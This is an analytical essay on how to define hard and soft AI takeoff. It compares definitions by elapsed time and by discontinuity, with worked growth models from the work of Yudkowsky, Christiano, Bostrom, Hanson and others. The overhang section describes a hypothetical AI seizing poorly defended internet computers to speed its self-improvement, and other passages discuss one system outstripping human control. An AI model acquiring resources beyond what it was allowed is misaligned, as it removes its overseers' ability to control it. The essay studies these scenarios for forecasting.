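# Hard and soft AI takeoff: should the distinction rest on a discontinuity or on elapsed time?

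## What do "hard" and "soft" takeoff mean, and how did two definitions arise?

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence, a *takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humanity. Writers call a takeoff hard if it is quick or sudden, and soft if it is drawn out or gradual, but the field has never settled whether speed or suddenness defines the distinction. Some writers define it by how long the transition takes, and others by whether capability growth breaks from its earlier pattern. Under both definitions, a takeoff is hard if it takes one afternoon after decades of slow progress and soft if it advances gradually over a century, which may be why writers used the same terms for both for so long.

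### The basic concepts

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system that can do the range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence would be far more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote one of the first long treatments of the subject, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak superintelligence, which thinks as a human does but enormously faster, from a strong one, which is to a human roughly what a human is to a chimpanzee. He also repeats a rough scale on which a "transhuman" mind might have three or four times the computing capacity of a person, and a superintelligence a hundred or a thousand times.

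In *recursive self-improvement*, AI improves the AI that does the next round of improving. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, the mathematician I. J. Good called the scenario in which this process reaches superintelligence an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's early example of such a loop is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted almost entirely of heuristics, which were rules of thumb written as short pieces of code. Some heuristics rewrote others, including the ones that did the rewriting. Many of the rewrites crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and kept running. It did not have general intelligence, and it did not lead to a takeoff.

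Whether a loop like that speeds up or peters out depends on the *returns to inputs*, meaning how much capability developers get from a given addition of compute (computing power), research effort or insight. If for ten years every doubling of compute has added five points to a system's test score, and the next doubling adds fifty, the returns have broken from their pattern. If instead every doubling keeps adding five points, but the time compute takes to double shrinks gradually from a year to a month, the score ends up climbing twelve times as fast even though the returns to compute have not changed.

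A *growth mode* is a period in which growth follows one rule, such as a fixed doubling time. The economist Robin Hanson sees economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020), Hanson thinks machine intelligence could start another, in which the world economy doubles within months.

### The clock in 2001

The glossary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* defines a "hard takeoff" as the scenario in which a mind goes from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". The definition depends only on elapsed time, not on a discontinuity or a particular mechanism, although Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement to drive the takeoff.

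Yudkowsky's glossary has no entry for "soft takeoff". He calls the opposite of a hard takeoff "slow" in a table that contrasts a slow takeoff of "months or years to transhumanity" with a hard one of "weeks or hours to superintelligence". The wording is loose. The hard takeoff has lengthened from days to weeks, and the two takeoffs end at different points, since a transhuman mind may fall well short of a superintelligence.

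The table's purpose explains why Yudkowsky used elapsed time. He was contrasting two meanings of "conservative". Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is conservative if he assumes half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer is conservative if she assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Yudkowsky wanted the designers of a benevolent AI to think like the engineer. He thought they should plan for changes so rapid that nobody could count on human input while the changes were under way, so the length of the takeoff was what mattered for his purpose. He also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

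The other idea appears less prominently in the same document. Yudkowsky's list of safeguards includes a "controlled ascent" feature, which would save the AI's state and halt it if improvement "suddenly accelerates". The feature responds to a change in the rate of improvement, so an AI that had improved at a very fast but steady pace from the start would never trigger it, even if it went from human level to superintelligence in a day.

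### From the clock to the curve and back

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008, in a long public argument with Hanson that became known as the "foom" debate, after a rough synonym for hard takeoff. He argued that an AI's growth should break from its past course at certain points, such as when it suddenly gains much more computing power or becomes able to do AI theory for itself. One reader replied that a hard takeoff, to him, meant "foom without warning", and that an AI that first had to become clever enough to rewrite an AI textbook might give people years or decades of notice. His reply added a further test, whether there is warning, since even a very short takeoff can be preceded by signs long in advance.

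The debate also tied hard takeoff to *locality*, the question of whether the gains go to one project or are spread over many. Barnett describes the traditional hard-takeoff position as a single system quickly outstripping the world's ability to control it. Hanson objected to the "single" part. He doubted that one project, or even a handful, would get so far ahead of everyone else, but he still expected fast change, with the economy doubling every few months. Someone who knew only that he opposed "hard takeoff" would probably have misjudged how fast he expected the world to change.

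In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped most of this vocabulary and returned to elapsed time, classifying takeoffs as fast, moderate or slow by durations that range from minutes to centuries. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, considers his categories consistent with common usage.

### "Continuous" parts from "slow"

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gave the curve-based reading the exact statement it had lacked, for technology in general. A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes a measure of progress substantially above what extrapolating from past progress would predict. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate of progress. If a measure has been rising by two points a year and one invention adds twenty at once, the size of the discontinuity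 is ten years. Barnett defined the opposite case, a *continuous takeoff*, as one in which the development of powerful AI follows roughly the path that past progress would have led people to expect. Neither definition limits how long the takeoff may last.

Meanwhile, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had defined "slow takeoff" in terms of economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. This definition has little to do with slowness. He thinks the disagreement is about the period before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, because a worse version of AGI would be easier to build and would have almost as large an effect. As he sees it, his opponents imagine AGI arriving in a world much like that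 of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive advantage.

On the "slow" view, AI therefore changes the world sooner, and Christiano put it in those terms. Yudkowsky (2021), responding to the essay line by line, called the phrasing disingenuous. He pointed out that people who hold the slow view usually expect the large effects to come later in calendar time, and that these effects are early only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Both have a point, since Christiano is measuring relative to superintelligence and Yudkowsky is measuring from the present.

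Sammy Martin (2020) separates discontinuity from speed in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Christiano had predicted that AI capable of producing 50 per cent annual economic growth would precede AI capable of producing 100 per cent, probably by years. Martin treats the length of that gap as a forecast rather than part of the definition, so a takeoff with a short gap still counts as continuous if capability rises without sudden jumps. In his account, a discontinuity requires a switch to a new growth mode, which would appear as a step in the level of capability (a *jump*) or in its rate of change (a *kink*). A fast takeoff requires only a growth mode that is steep enough. One candidate is *hyperbolic growth*, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before.

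Once the terms were separated, the old dispute looked smaller. In *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), Martin claims that almost everyone expects very fast progress once AGI exists. He says the main disagreement is whether that progress will be sudden and discontinuous, as Yudkowsky expects, or continuous but still very fast by historical standards, as Christiano and Hanson expect. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* objects that people use "continuous" even for rapid change, so long as slightly less rapid change comes first, and that the label hides what each camp believes.

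### Barnett's catalogue

Barnett had begun collecting definitions out of frustration. People would argue for a slow or a fast takeoff, and when he asked what they meant, they would describe something quite different from what he had supposed. The table lists the main definitions he collected that offer some kind of test, with the quantity an observer would need to know to apply each.

| Usage | The test | What an observer needs to know |
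|---|---|---|
| Foom, or hard takeoff (Yudkowsky) | One system quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it | The leading system's power relative to everyone else's |
| Fast takeoff (Bostrom) | Human level to strong superintelligence in minutes, hours or days | Clock time between two levels |
| Continuous takeoff (Barnett) | Powerful AI arrives roughly on the path of past progress | Distance from an extrapolated trend |
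| Slow takeoff (Christiano) | A four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling | World output |
| Soft takeoff (Tobias Baumann) | The share of economic activity due to autonomous AI rises slowly | That share, and a choice of time scale |
| No takeoff | Economic growth never reaches a very high rate, perhaps 30 per cent a year | World output |
| Event horizon | Beyond some date, current models of future progress fail | Whether forecasts still work |

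Of the seven definitions, only Bostrom's depends solely on elapsed time, and only two, continuous takeoff and the event horizon, depend directly on whether the past is a guide to the future. Barnett remarks that those two are nearly opposites.

In his entry, Baumann allows for measuring elapsed time as "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of economic growth, or "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. A year of rapid change could then count as more than a year of slow change. He also wants to avoid thresholds such as "human-level", because AI will probably surpass people in some domains long before others. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Barnett also includes, similarly objects to dividing AI into systems that improve themselves and systems that do not, because technology already helps make better technology. He sees a continuum, from the whole world working to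 improve a system to a single system improving only itself.

Barnett acknowledges a weakness in his own entry. If Hanson is right about growth modes, someone extrapolating from eighteenth-century growth would have badly underestimated growth in the nineteenth, so whether a change is "in line with past progress" depends on which past period one chooses.

The LessWrong wiki combines several of these tests. It defines a soft takeoff by duration alone, as an AGI improving itself over years or decades. It says a hard takeoff happens in "minutes, days, or months", then adds that the increase in capability is fast, abrupt and local. A takeoff that lasted eight months, followed a smooth curve and was shared among ten companies would be short enough to count as hard, but it would be neither abrupt nor local. It would also be too short to count as soft. The definition works only if short takeoffs are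 also abrupt and local, as in the scenario Yudkowsky had in mind.

### The 2024 dispute over "slow"

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, Raemon (2024) argues that "slow" misleads people who take the word in its ordinary sense, especially policymakers. Raemon proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In a smooth takeoff, AI at each stage helps to produce more AI, and the help accumulates. In a sharp takeoff, nobody tends to seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon therefore weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one.

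Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the point with two graphs. When the curves are overlaid, the "slow" takeoff is higher than the "fast" one at every date, so it is faster in the sense that it reaches any given level sooner. Bostrom instead measures the time from human level to superintelligence, and by that measure the slow takeoff may still be slower. A commenter on Raemon's post took "faster" in a third sense, to describe the slope of the curve.

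A poll beneath the post collected nine pairs of terms, including the old "fast" and "slow". Some pairs describe the shape of a takeoff (smooth and sharp, continuous and discontinuous), others describe its length (long and short), and one, predictable and unpredictable, is about forecasting. Raemon would also have accepted "hard" and "soft" as a second choice because they have the longer history. But that history starts with a definition in days and hours, so those terms would bring back the reference to elapsed time.

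Other commenters wanted to keep elapsed time in the definition. One thought that the key quantity was the time between the first transformatively useful AI and the first AI that is superhuman across the board, which "smooth" does not capture. Suppose, he said, that AI improves purely through larger training runs, that superintelligence takes 10³⁴ computing operations, and that transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³, or 30% of that. Developers might close that gap in a year even if progress were smooth throughout. Another commenter distrusted all the paired terms, because one person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months. He preferred to name a start and an end and say how long it might take to get from one to the other.

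In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra still gives the time from AGI to superintelligence as the classic definition of takeoff speed, though she concedes that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are both slippery terms. In the view she labels "slow", the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

The two definitions disagree if the curve in the training-run example is made steeper. In the steeper version, AI capability has followed a single formula for decades, with each doubling somewhat quicker than the last, and the formula still holds as AI goes from human level to far beyond it in four days. The curve has no jump or kink, and a forecaster who had found the formula years earlier could have predicted the week. This is a hard takeoff under Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary, but not under a definition that requires a break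 in the pattern.

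## What would a discontinuity in the returns to compute and insight be?

The strongest reason to define hard takeoff by a discontinuity is that a discontinuity limits what people can know in advance. Researchers will have measured how much capability they get from more compute or from a new idea, but those measurements no longer hold after the discontinuity, and researchers may learn this only by crossing it. Their measurements remain valid if the curve is unbroken, however steep it is.

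*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the danger of extrapolating with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in December 1942. As the team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose after each step and then settled. Fermi then ordered a twelve-inch step and predicted that the level would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier readings would have expected it to settle again. Fermi predicted the change because he understood neutrons and uranium, and Yudkowsky worries that nobody understands intelligence that well.

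### Jumps, kinks and new growth modes

A break in a curve can take at least three forms. In a jump, capability is 100 points one day and 200 the next. In a kink, capability is still 100 the next day, but it now grows by 100 points a year instead of 10. In a switch to a new growth mode, the growth rule changes, for example from a fixed number of points a year to a fixed percentage.

In his 2020 definition, Martin treats a jump or a kink, "a step function in the capability of AI or in the rate of change", as the sign of a new growth mode. But a new growth mode can begin without either. Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 100, then grows continuously at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Ten per cent of 100 is 10 points, so neither the level nor the slope jumps at the switch. Capability is about 272 after ten years, where the old rule would have given 200, and about 2,009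 after thirty years, where it would have given 400. A forecaster who extended the old line would be badly wrong even though there was no step.

A discontinuity can also occur without a change in growth mode. One invention might add 100 points overnight, after which growth returns to 10 points a year. By AI Impacts' measure, that jump is a ten-year discontinuity.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines a discontinuity as a very large and sudden gain that the previous trend would not have implied. The gain need not be discontinuous in the mathematical sense. Most writers on takeoff probably mean something like this, since nobody expects infinite slopes.

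### Returns to inputs and progress over time

All of these curves plot capability against time. The returns to compute and insight are a different curve, which plots capability against what developers put in. Write *x* for the inputs and *F*(*x*) for the capability they produce. The slope *F*′(*x*) is the gain from one more unit of input, and by the chain rule

rate of progress = *F*′(*x*) × d*x*/d*t*,

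where d*x*/d*t* is how fast developers add inputs. Progress can therefore speed up because each unit of input yields more or because the units arrive faster.

A perfectly smooth *F* can produce a very short takeoff. Suppose every doubling of compute adds 10 points, with human level at 100 points and superintelligence at 200. Going from human level to superintelligence then takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much compute. With the same returns to compute, this takes five years if compute doubles every six months and ten days if it doubles every day.

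Capability can also rise slowly after a kink in *F*. Suppose each unit of input adds 1 point up to 100 units and 10 points after that, a tenfold improvement in returns. Developers have been adding 5 units a year, but just as they reach the kink, a chip shortage limits them to half a unit a year. Capability rose by 1 × 5 = 5 points a year before the kink, and it rises by 10 × 0.5 = 5 points a year after it. The next 100 points take twenty years, and a graph of capability against time is a straight line.

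So defining a discontinuity by returns can give a different result from defining it by progress. Under Martin's wording, which refers to change over time, the chip-shortage case has no discontinuity, but it has a large one if we consider only the returns. Insight comes in discrete ideas, so *F* always has small steps when examined closely enough, and the dispute is over whether any step is large.

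The mechanisms that people have proposed for a break differ in which factor they change, and some of the best-known ones leave *F* alone.

### Folding the improvement curve

Yudkowsky's main argument in 2008 was about what happens when AI starts doing AI research. Until then, human brains, which stay much the same, drive the improvement. Afterwards, AI improves itself, which he described as folding the curve in on itself. He compared this to reinvesting the returns on a bond. An investor who collects a constant return has *y* = *mt* after time *t*. An investor who uses the returns to buy more bonds has d*y*/d*t* = *my*, whose solution is *y* = *e*^(*mt*). With *m* at 0.1 a year, the first formula gives 5 after fifty years and the second gives 148.

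He expected AI to improve faster than compound interest. Computing power had grown exponentially with human researchers working on it, and he thought it would be odd if growth stayed merely exponential once the improving computers took over the research. As an extreme case he mentioned d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*, without claiming that AI would literally follow it. Starting from *y* = 0, the solution is *y* = −ln(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

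From this he concluded that a folded process should either peter out quickly, because improvements fail to produce further improvements, or "go FOOM". He likened a soft takeoff to flying through a keyhole, because it would need a law of diminishing returns with exactly the right strength.

One commenter answered that the constant *m* can take any value. At *m* = 0.07 a year, *y* doubles about every ten years and takes a century to grow a thousandfold. At *m* = 0.07 a day, the same growth takes about a hundred days. The equation is the same in both cases and doesn't separate fast growth from slow. This seems right about speed. Folding changes the growth mode, but we can't tell how fast the growth will be without an estimate of *m*.

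A gradual takeoff also seems possible under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky suggested. In the family of growth equations d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*^*p*, *y* is capability and *p* measures how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. If *p* is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential but never stops. With *p* = ½ and *m* = 1 a year, a system starting at 1 reaches 4 after two years and 100 after eighteen. Steady exponential growth requires *p* to be exactly 1, but a whole range of values below 1 can produce a gradual takeoff.

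Another reader made the objection by asking how Yudkowsky, who admitted that nobody can do the quantitative modelling, could say that the takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without predicting an asteroid's exact path. The keyhole is the human timescale, and he argued that it occupies a small part of the possible range, so AI will probably be either too slow to matter or too fast to follow. His reply shows that the keyhole argument is about elapsed time. It gives a reason to expect a short takeoff whether or not there is a discontinuity. The reader argued that AI starts out tied to the human timescale because, for years, humans do all the work of improving it.

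Christiano objects that the loop does not switch on all at once. He expects AI that helps AI research a little to come first, then AI that accelerates it somewhat, and then AI that accelerates it greatly. Astral Codex Ten gives examples of the stages: coding assistants such as Codex, then systems that help to predict good parameter values, then near-human systems that do the vast majority of the research. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano added that AI should still be improving on the same timescale as before when it takes over its own improvement from humans. If so, the growth mode would change without a jump or a kink. For example, if growth switches from 10 points a year to 10 per cent a year when the level is 100, the slope at the switch is 10 points a year on both sides.

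In his 2021 reply, Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first but denies that they must have proportionate effects. A laboratory might use an early system as a minor assistant on a dozen experiments unrelated to improving the system itself. It might let only the successor work on its own design, then give it ten times the computing time when it does well. The precursor would have existed without accelerating anything. Christiano's argument therefore depends on people applying weak systems to AI research about as soon as that is worthwhile. He thinks they will, because they will already be searching hard for anything to optimise.

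AI Impacts does not count a feedback loop as a strict discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, although a fast enough loop would look much like one. It adds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run far enough to dominate anything. Hanson had made a similar point in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the 2008 posts. He writes that sets of tools sometimes improve one another in a rapid "storm", but that storms usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

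Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help to build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community. Yudkowsky blames weak recursion. He later argued that nobody has been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in a bigger brain or faster neurons, and that an AI could do the equivalent. The cases do differ in this way, but the difference affects how fast inputs accumulate and does not create a discontinuity in the returns to each input.

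*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats whether there will be an intelligence explosion and whether there will be a discontinuity as separate questions. It interprets Yudkowsky as expecting both an explosion and a discontinuity near human level, Christiano as expecting the explosion without the discontinuity, and Hanson as expecting neither.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom put the matter in a single equation in *Superintelligence*:

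rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Together they give something close to the product of *F*′(*x*) and d*x*/d*t*. Optimization power corresponds to d*x*/d*t*, the speed at which inputs arrive, and low recalcitrance corresponds to high returns, or a large *F*′(*x*).

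Bostrom's *crossover* is the point at which much of the optimization power comes from the AI itself. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, reports his view that rising optimization power could by itself produce a fast or medium takeoff after that point, and that recalcitrance will probably fall too. He concludes that a fast or medium takeoff looks likely but does not exclude a slow one.

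Whether the crossover is a discontinuity depends on how the AI's contribution begins. Suppose humans supply 10 units of optimization power, recalcitrance stays at 1, and the AI supplies 0.1 units for each point of its own intelligence. At 100 points the AI supplies as much as the humans do. Intelligence grows by 19 points a year at 90 points, by 20 at 100 and by 21 at 110, so the growth rate doesn't jump at the crossover. Suppose instead that the AI contributes nothing until it reaches 100 points and then supplies its 10 units at once. The growth rate jumps from 10 to 20 points a year, which puts a kink in the intelligence curve. Martin reads Bostrom's diagram in this second way, with one sudden change of rate at the human baseline and another at the crossover. He redraws it with a steady acceleration that begins well before human level and ends up about as steep. Bostrom's equation is compatible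 with both drawings.

### Missing insights and missing gears

A sudden fall in recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, would be a discontinuity in the returns themselves. A 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example, in which programmers take a long time to find one key insight. When they find it, "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level" without stopping in between.

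How plausible such a discontinuity is depends partly on how many insights are still missing. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes for simplicity that the remaining breakthroughs are of similar size, so the last one is a large step only if few remain. It defines "few" as at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning and at most nine smaller breakthroughs. An intermediate number would be three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 breakthroughs, which is similar to or somewhat more than the number in the history of AI so far. The project has not settled on a definition of a fundamental breakthrough, so these ranges are closer to statements of opinion than to measurements.

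The last step could also be large because everything else depends on it, like a missing gear in an otherwise complete machine. The same source's example is whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software. An emulation that is 99 per cent complete presumably provides far less than 99 per cent of a working mind.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell has listed four abilities that still need conceptual breakthroughs: language and common sense, cumulative learning, discovering hierarchy, and managing one's own mental activity. A system might score 1 on three of these and 0.1 on the fourth, on a scale from 0 to 1. If overall capability is the average of the scores, it starts at 0.775, and raising the last score to 1 increases it by less than a third. If overall capability is the product, it starts at 0.1, and the same improvement multiplies it by ten. Martin describes the disagreement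 between Christiano and MIRI in roughly these terms. Christiano thinks that an AI lacking one such ability would still be reasonably capable, and MIRI thinks it would be far less capable. Even on the product view, progress is gradual if the last score rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 over ten years, so a discontinuity requires the missing ability to arrive all at once as well as be essential.

Martin thinks that most technologies combine many small innovations and usually work fairly well without some of them. Guns, for example, started out worse than crossbows and overtook them through a long series of improvements. He finds two kinds of exception. Heavier-than-air flight arrived suddenly, mostly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because, he says, a bomb with one part missing is mostly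 useless metal. If AGI is as valuable as people expect, many people will be working on it, so anyone arguing for a discontinuity has to argue that intelligence, like the bomb, is mostly useless until every part is in place.

Some people expect a discontinuity because a single simple algorithm may underlie most of intelligence. AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. This reply would fail if intelligence were unusually simple even compared with those inventions, and if very simple inventions tended to cause discontinuities.

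### Critical thresholds

In the nuclear analogy, Fermi's key number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Below 1, each starting neutron produces a chain that dies out, with 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total. That comes to 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Above 1, the sum has no limit. Each added brick changes *k* only slightly, and the brick that takes *k* past 1 is no different from the others, but after it is added the chain reaction grows instead of dying out.

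Yudkowsky asks what the equivalent of *k* is for intelligence, the return on reinvesting cognitive work in better cognition, and sketches three cases.

If *k* is below 1, the result is a fizzle. An AI that invests work *w* in itself gets back only log(*w*), reinvests that to get log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithms are to base 10, the returns are 3, then 3.0013, then almost exactly 3.0013 again. If *k* is just above 1, the result is what he calls combustion, in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. He attributes this view roughly to Hanson. If *k* is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, the result is an explosion.

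The Chicago pile illustrates why the speed of reinvestment matters. Its *k* was 1.0006, but about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, *k* was 0.9946, and these delayed neutrons kept the doubling time at two minutes. If *k* had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. An AI that must wait for someone to build a chip factory resembles the actual pile, while one that can rewrite its own software within hours is closer to the faster, more dangerous case.

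Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing by analogy and that uranium serves only as a simple process to start from. The arithmetic of the pile also partly supports the other side. As *k* approaches 1, the pile amplifies each neutron tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, so a weaker form of the reaction does come first. Yudkowsky would answer, as he did in 2021, that an almost critical pile did precede the critical one, by about an hour. The amount of warning depends on how quickly people add bricks. Martin concludes that a threshold in AI needs its own argument, since rapid growth above human level does not show that the growth begins suddenly.

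A threshold could also lie in a technology's uses, as when boats improve gradually until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with an economic argument. Suppose that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres a second, and that existing guns reach only 100. Manufacturers will then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make a gun that passes the threshold. When that gun appears, bullet speed may jump, but value for money barely changes. AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and has only one supporting case, nuclear weapons, whose explosive power per unit of mass jumped while their cost-effectiveness may not have.

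Yudkowsky expects the opposite pattern, with smooth technical progress and sudden effects. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to begin replacing other methods. Both patterns are possible, so a claim of discontinuity is vague unless the speaker specifies which quantity is supposed to jump.

### Hardware and knowledge overhang

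An *overhang* is an existing stock of some input that AI cannot yet use. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years shrink to five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger stock of computers. Yudkowsky stipulates that the AI is no more efficient than before and has only moved along its existing input–output curve. In the terms used above, *F* is unchanged and d*x*/d*t* has jumped. The result could be a kink in progress over time without any break in returns.

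He thought there was a subtler overhang in speed. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, so an algorithm that used them properly might think far faster than a person. There may also be an overhang of knowledge. Martin's example is an AI that suddenly acquires human-like language comprehension and can then read every existing book.

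A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion from the same reading group, replies that overhangs of hardware and content are one-off events that have probably been used up already, and concludes that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power. AI Impacts argues that if more hardware brings outsized improvements, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reaches any given level. It also argues that the ease of copying software can amplify a discontinuity but can hardly start one, because each copy of a new program normally replaces a slightly worse program already running on the same machine.

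These replies are strong against overhangs that developers could have exploited themselves, but weaker against the case of stolen computers, which were never available to a law-abiding laboratory.

### From chimpanzees to humans

The remaining argument is based on human evolution, the one known case of general intelligence appearing. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of human DNA, by the figure Yudkowsky used in 2008, and their brains have a similar gross anatomy, but only humans have gone to the Moon. He took this to "lightly" suggest a critical threshold, at which a few last changes turn a moderately good mind into an enormously capable one. He hedged the point because the human and chimpanzee lines separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to have accumulated.

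In 2013 he used the same history to argue that intelligence apparently does not require exponentially more effort for each further gain, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This counts against a fizzle, but it is not evidence of a discontinuity, because a smooth curve would produce returns that hold up steadily over millions of years. Someone who finds the argument convincing could still expect a takeoff that is fast and continuous.

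Christiano answers the threshold argument by saying that evolution was not selecting for what humans are good at. Chimpanzees are of little use for building reactors because they were never selected for it. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he says that evolution can easily shift from not selecting for a trait to selecting for it, and that nothing analogous will happen to AI projects as a whole, which aim at usefulness throughout. He also answers the objection that evolution always selects for fitness and that humans have taken over the world. He replies that evolution cannot select for skills in advance of the generations to which they will matter, and that it acts on individuals, who benefit much less from intelligence than the group does.

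AI Impacts adds that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to superior individual minds. To avoid these objections, one of Christiano's readers compared humans with each other, noting that the mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of about ordinary size but was vastly better than most people at producing technology. Christiano answered that the same reply applies within our species, though less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical aptitude in humans than in chimpanzees.

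Yudkowsky (2021) regards the reply as an argument from ignorance. Evolution was not selecting for usefulness, but that does not show what the curve would have looked like if it had been. A fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape opened up a great many domains at once, including ones, such as nuclear engineering, that no ancestor ever faced. So for some possible minds, a small change in design brings a large gain in generality, and AI developers might come across such a design. This is a fair inference about what is possible, but it does not show that developers will find such a design before they have built many useful systems that generalise less well.

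Whether the chimpanzee case shows a change in returns depends on how selection for general intelligence varied over time. If selection was constant and capability suddenly took off, the returns must have changed. But they could have been smooth throughout if selection was weak for most of the period and then became strong. Yudkowsky assumed in his 2008 argument that the pressure on the human line was constant. Martin, who sides with Christiano here, says there is no evidence of roughly constant effort. He compares the appearance of human intelligence to that of the aeroplane, where little happened until a burst of work produced a great deal.

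## Can a continuous curve be as abrupt as a jump?

Even if the sceptics about thresholds are right and the returns to compute and insight never change discontinuously, a takeoff could be over before anyone had time to respond, because a smooth curve can be arbitrarily steep. This is the main objection to the discontinuity definition. Such a takeoff would not count as hard under that definition, even though people would have as little time to respond as if capability had jumped.

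### Ten days on an unbroken curve

The simplest example is a hyperbolic curve. Let capability *I* start at 1 and obey

d*I*/d*t* = *I*².

Dividing both sides by *I*² and integrating gives 1 − 1/*I* = *t*, or

*I* = 1/(1 − *t*).

Capability reaches 10 at *t* = 0.9, 100 at *t* = 0.99 and 1,000 at *t* = 0.999, and the formula goes to infinity at *t* = 1. The table shows how long each tenfold rise takes if one unit of time is three years.

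| Rise in capability | Time units | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.9 | 2.7 years |
| 10 to 100 | 0.09 | 99 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.009 | 10 days |

The level and the slope both change gradually at every point before *t* = 1, including where the level reaches 100, and the same rule holds throughout. If 100 were human level and 1,000 superintelligence, the takeoff would last ten days without a jump, a kink or a new growth mode.

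The curve would look like a jump to anyone who checked it only occasionally. Suppose a laboratory tests its AI every three months. The first twelve readings are 1, 1.09, 1.2, 1.33, 1.5, 1.71, 2, 2.4, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The thirteenth test falls on the day the formula reaches infinity, so the rise from 12 to 1,000 happens between two tests.

A defender of the discontinuity definition can reasonably reply that the reciprocals of those readings, 12/12, 11/12, 10/12 and so on, fall in a straight line toward zero. Someone who plotted them could predict the final quarter more than two years ahead, and no such plot exists for a true jump. But only people who have found the right formula and trust it would get this warning. Halfway through the three years, capability has only doubled, from 1 to 2. A forecaster who assumed ordinary exponential growth would expect it to double again, to 4, by the end.

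### A break followed by a century of growth

Conversely, growth can remain slow after a break in the trend. If capability has been growing by 3 per cent a year and the rate changes overnight to 6 per cent, the curve has a kink and the old trend no longer predicts future growth. Yet a thousandfold rise at the new rate still takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln 1.06, or about 118 years, compared with 234 at the old rate.

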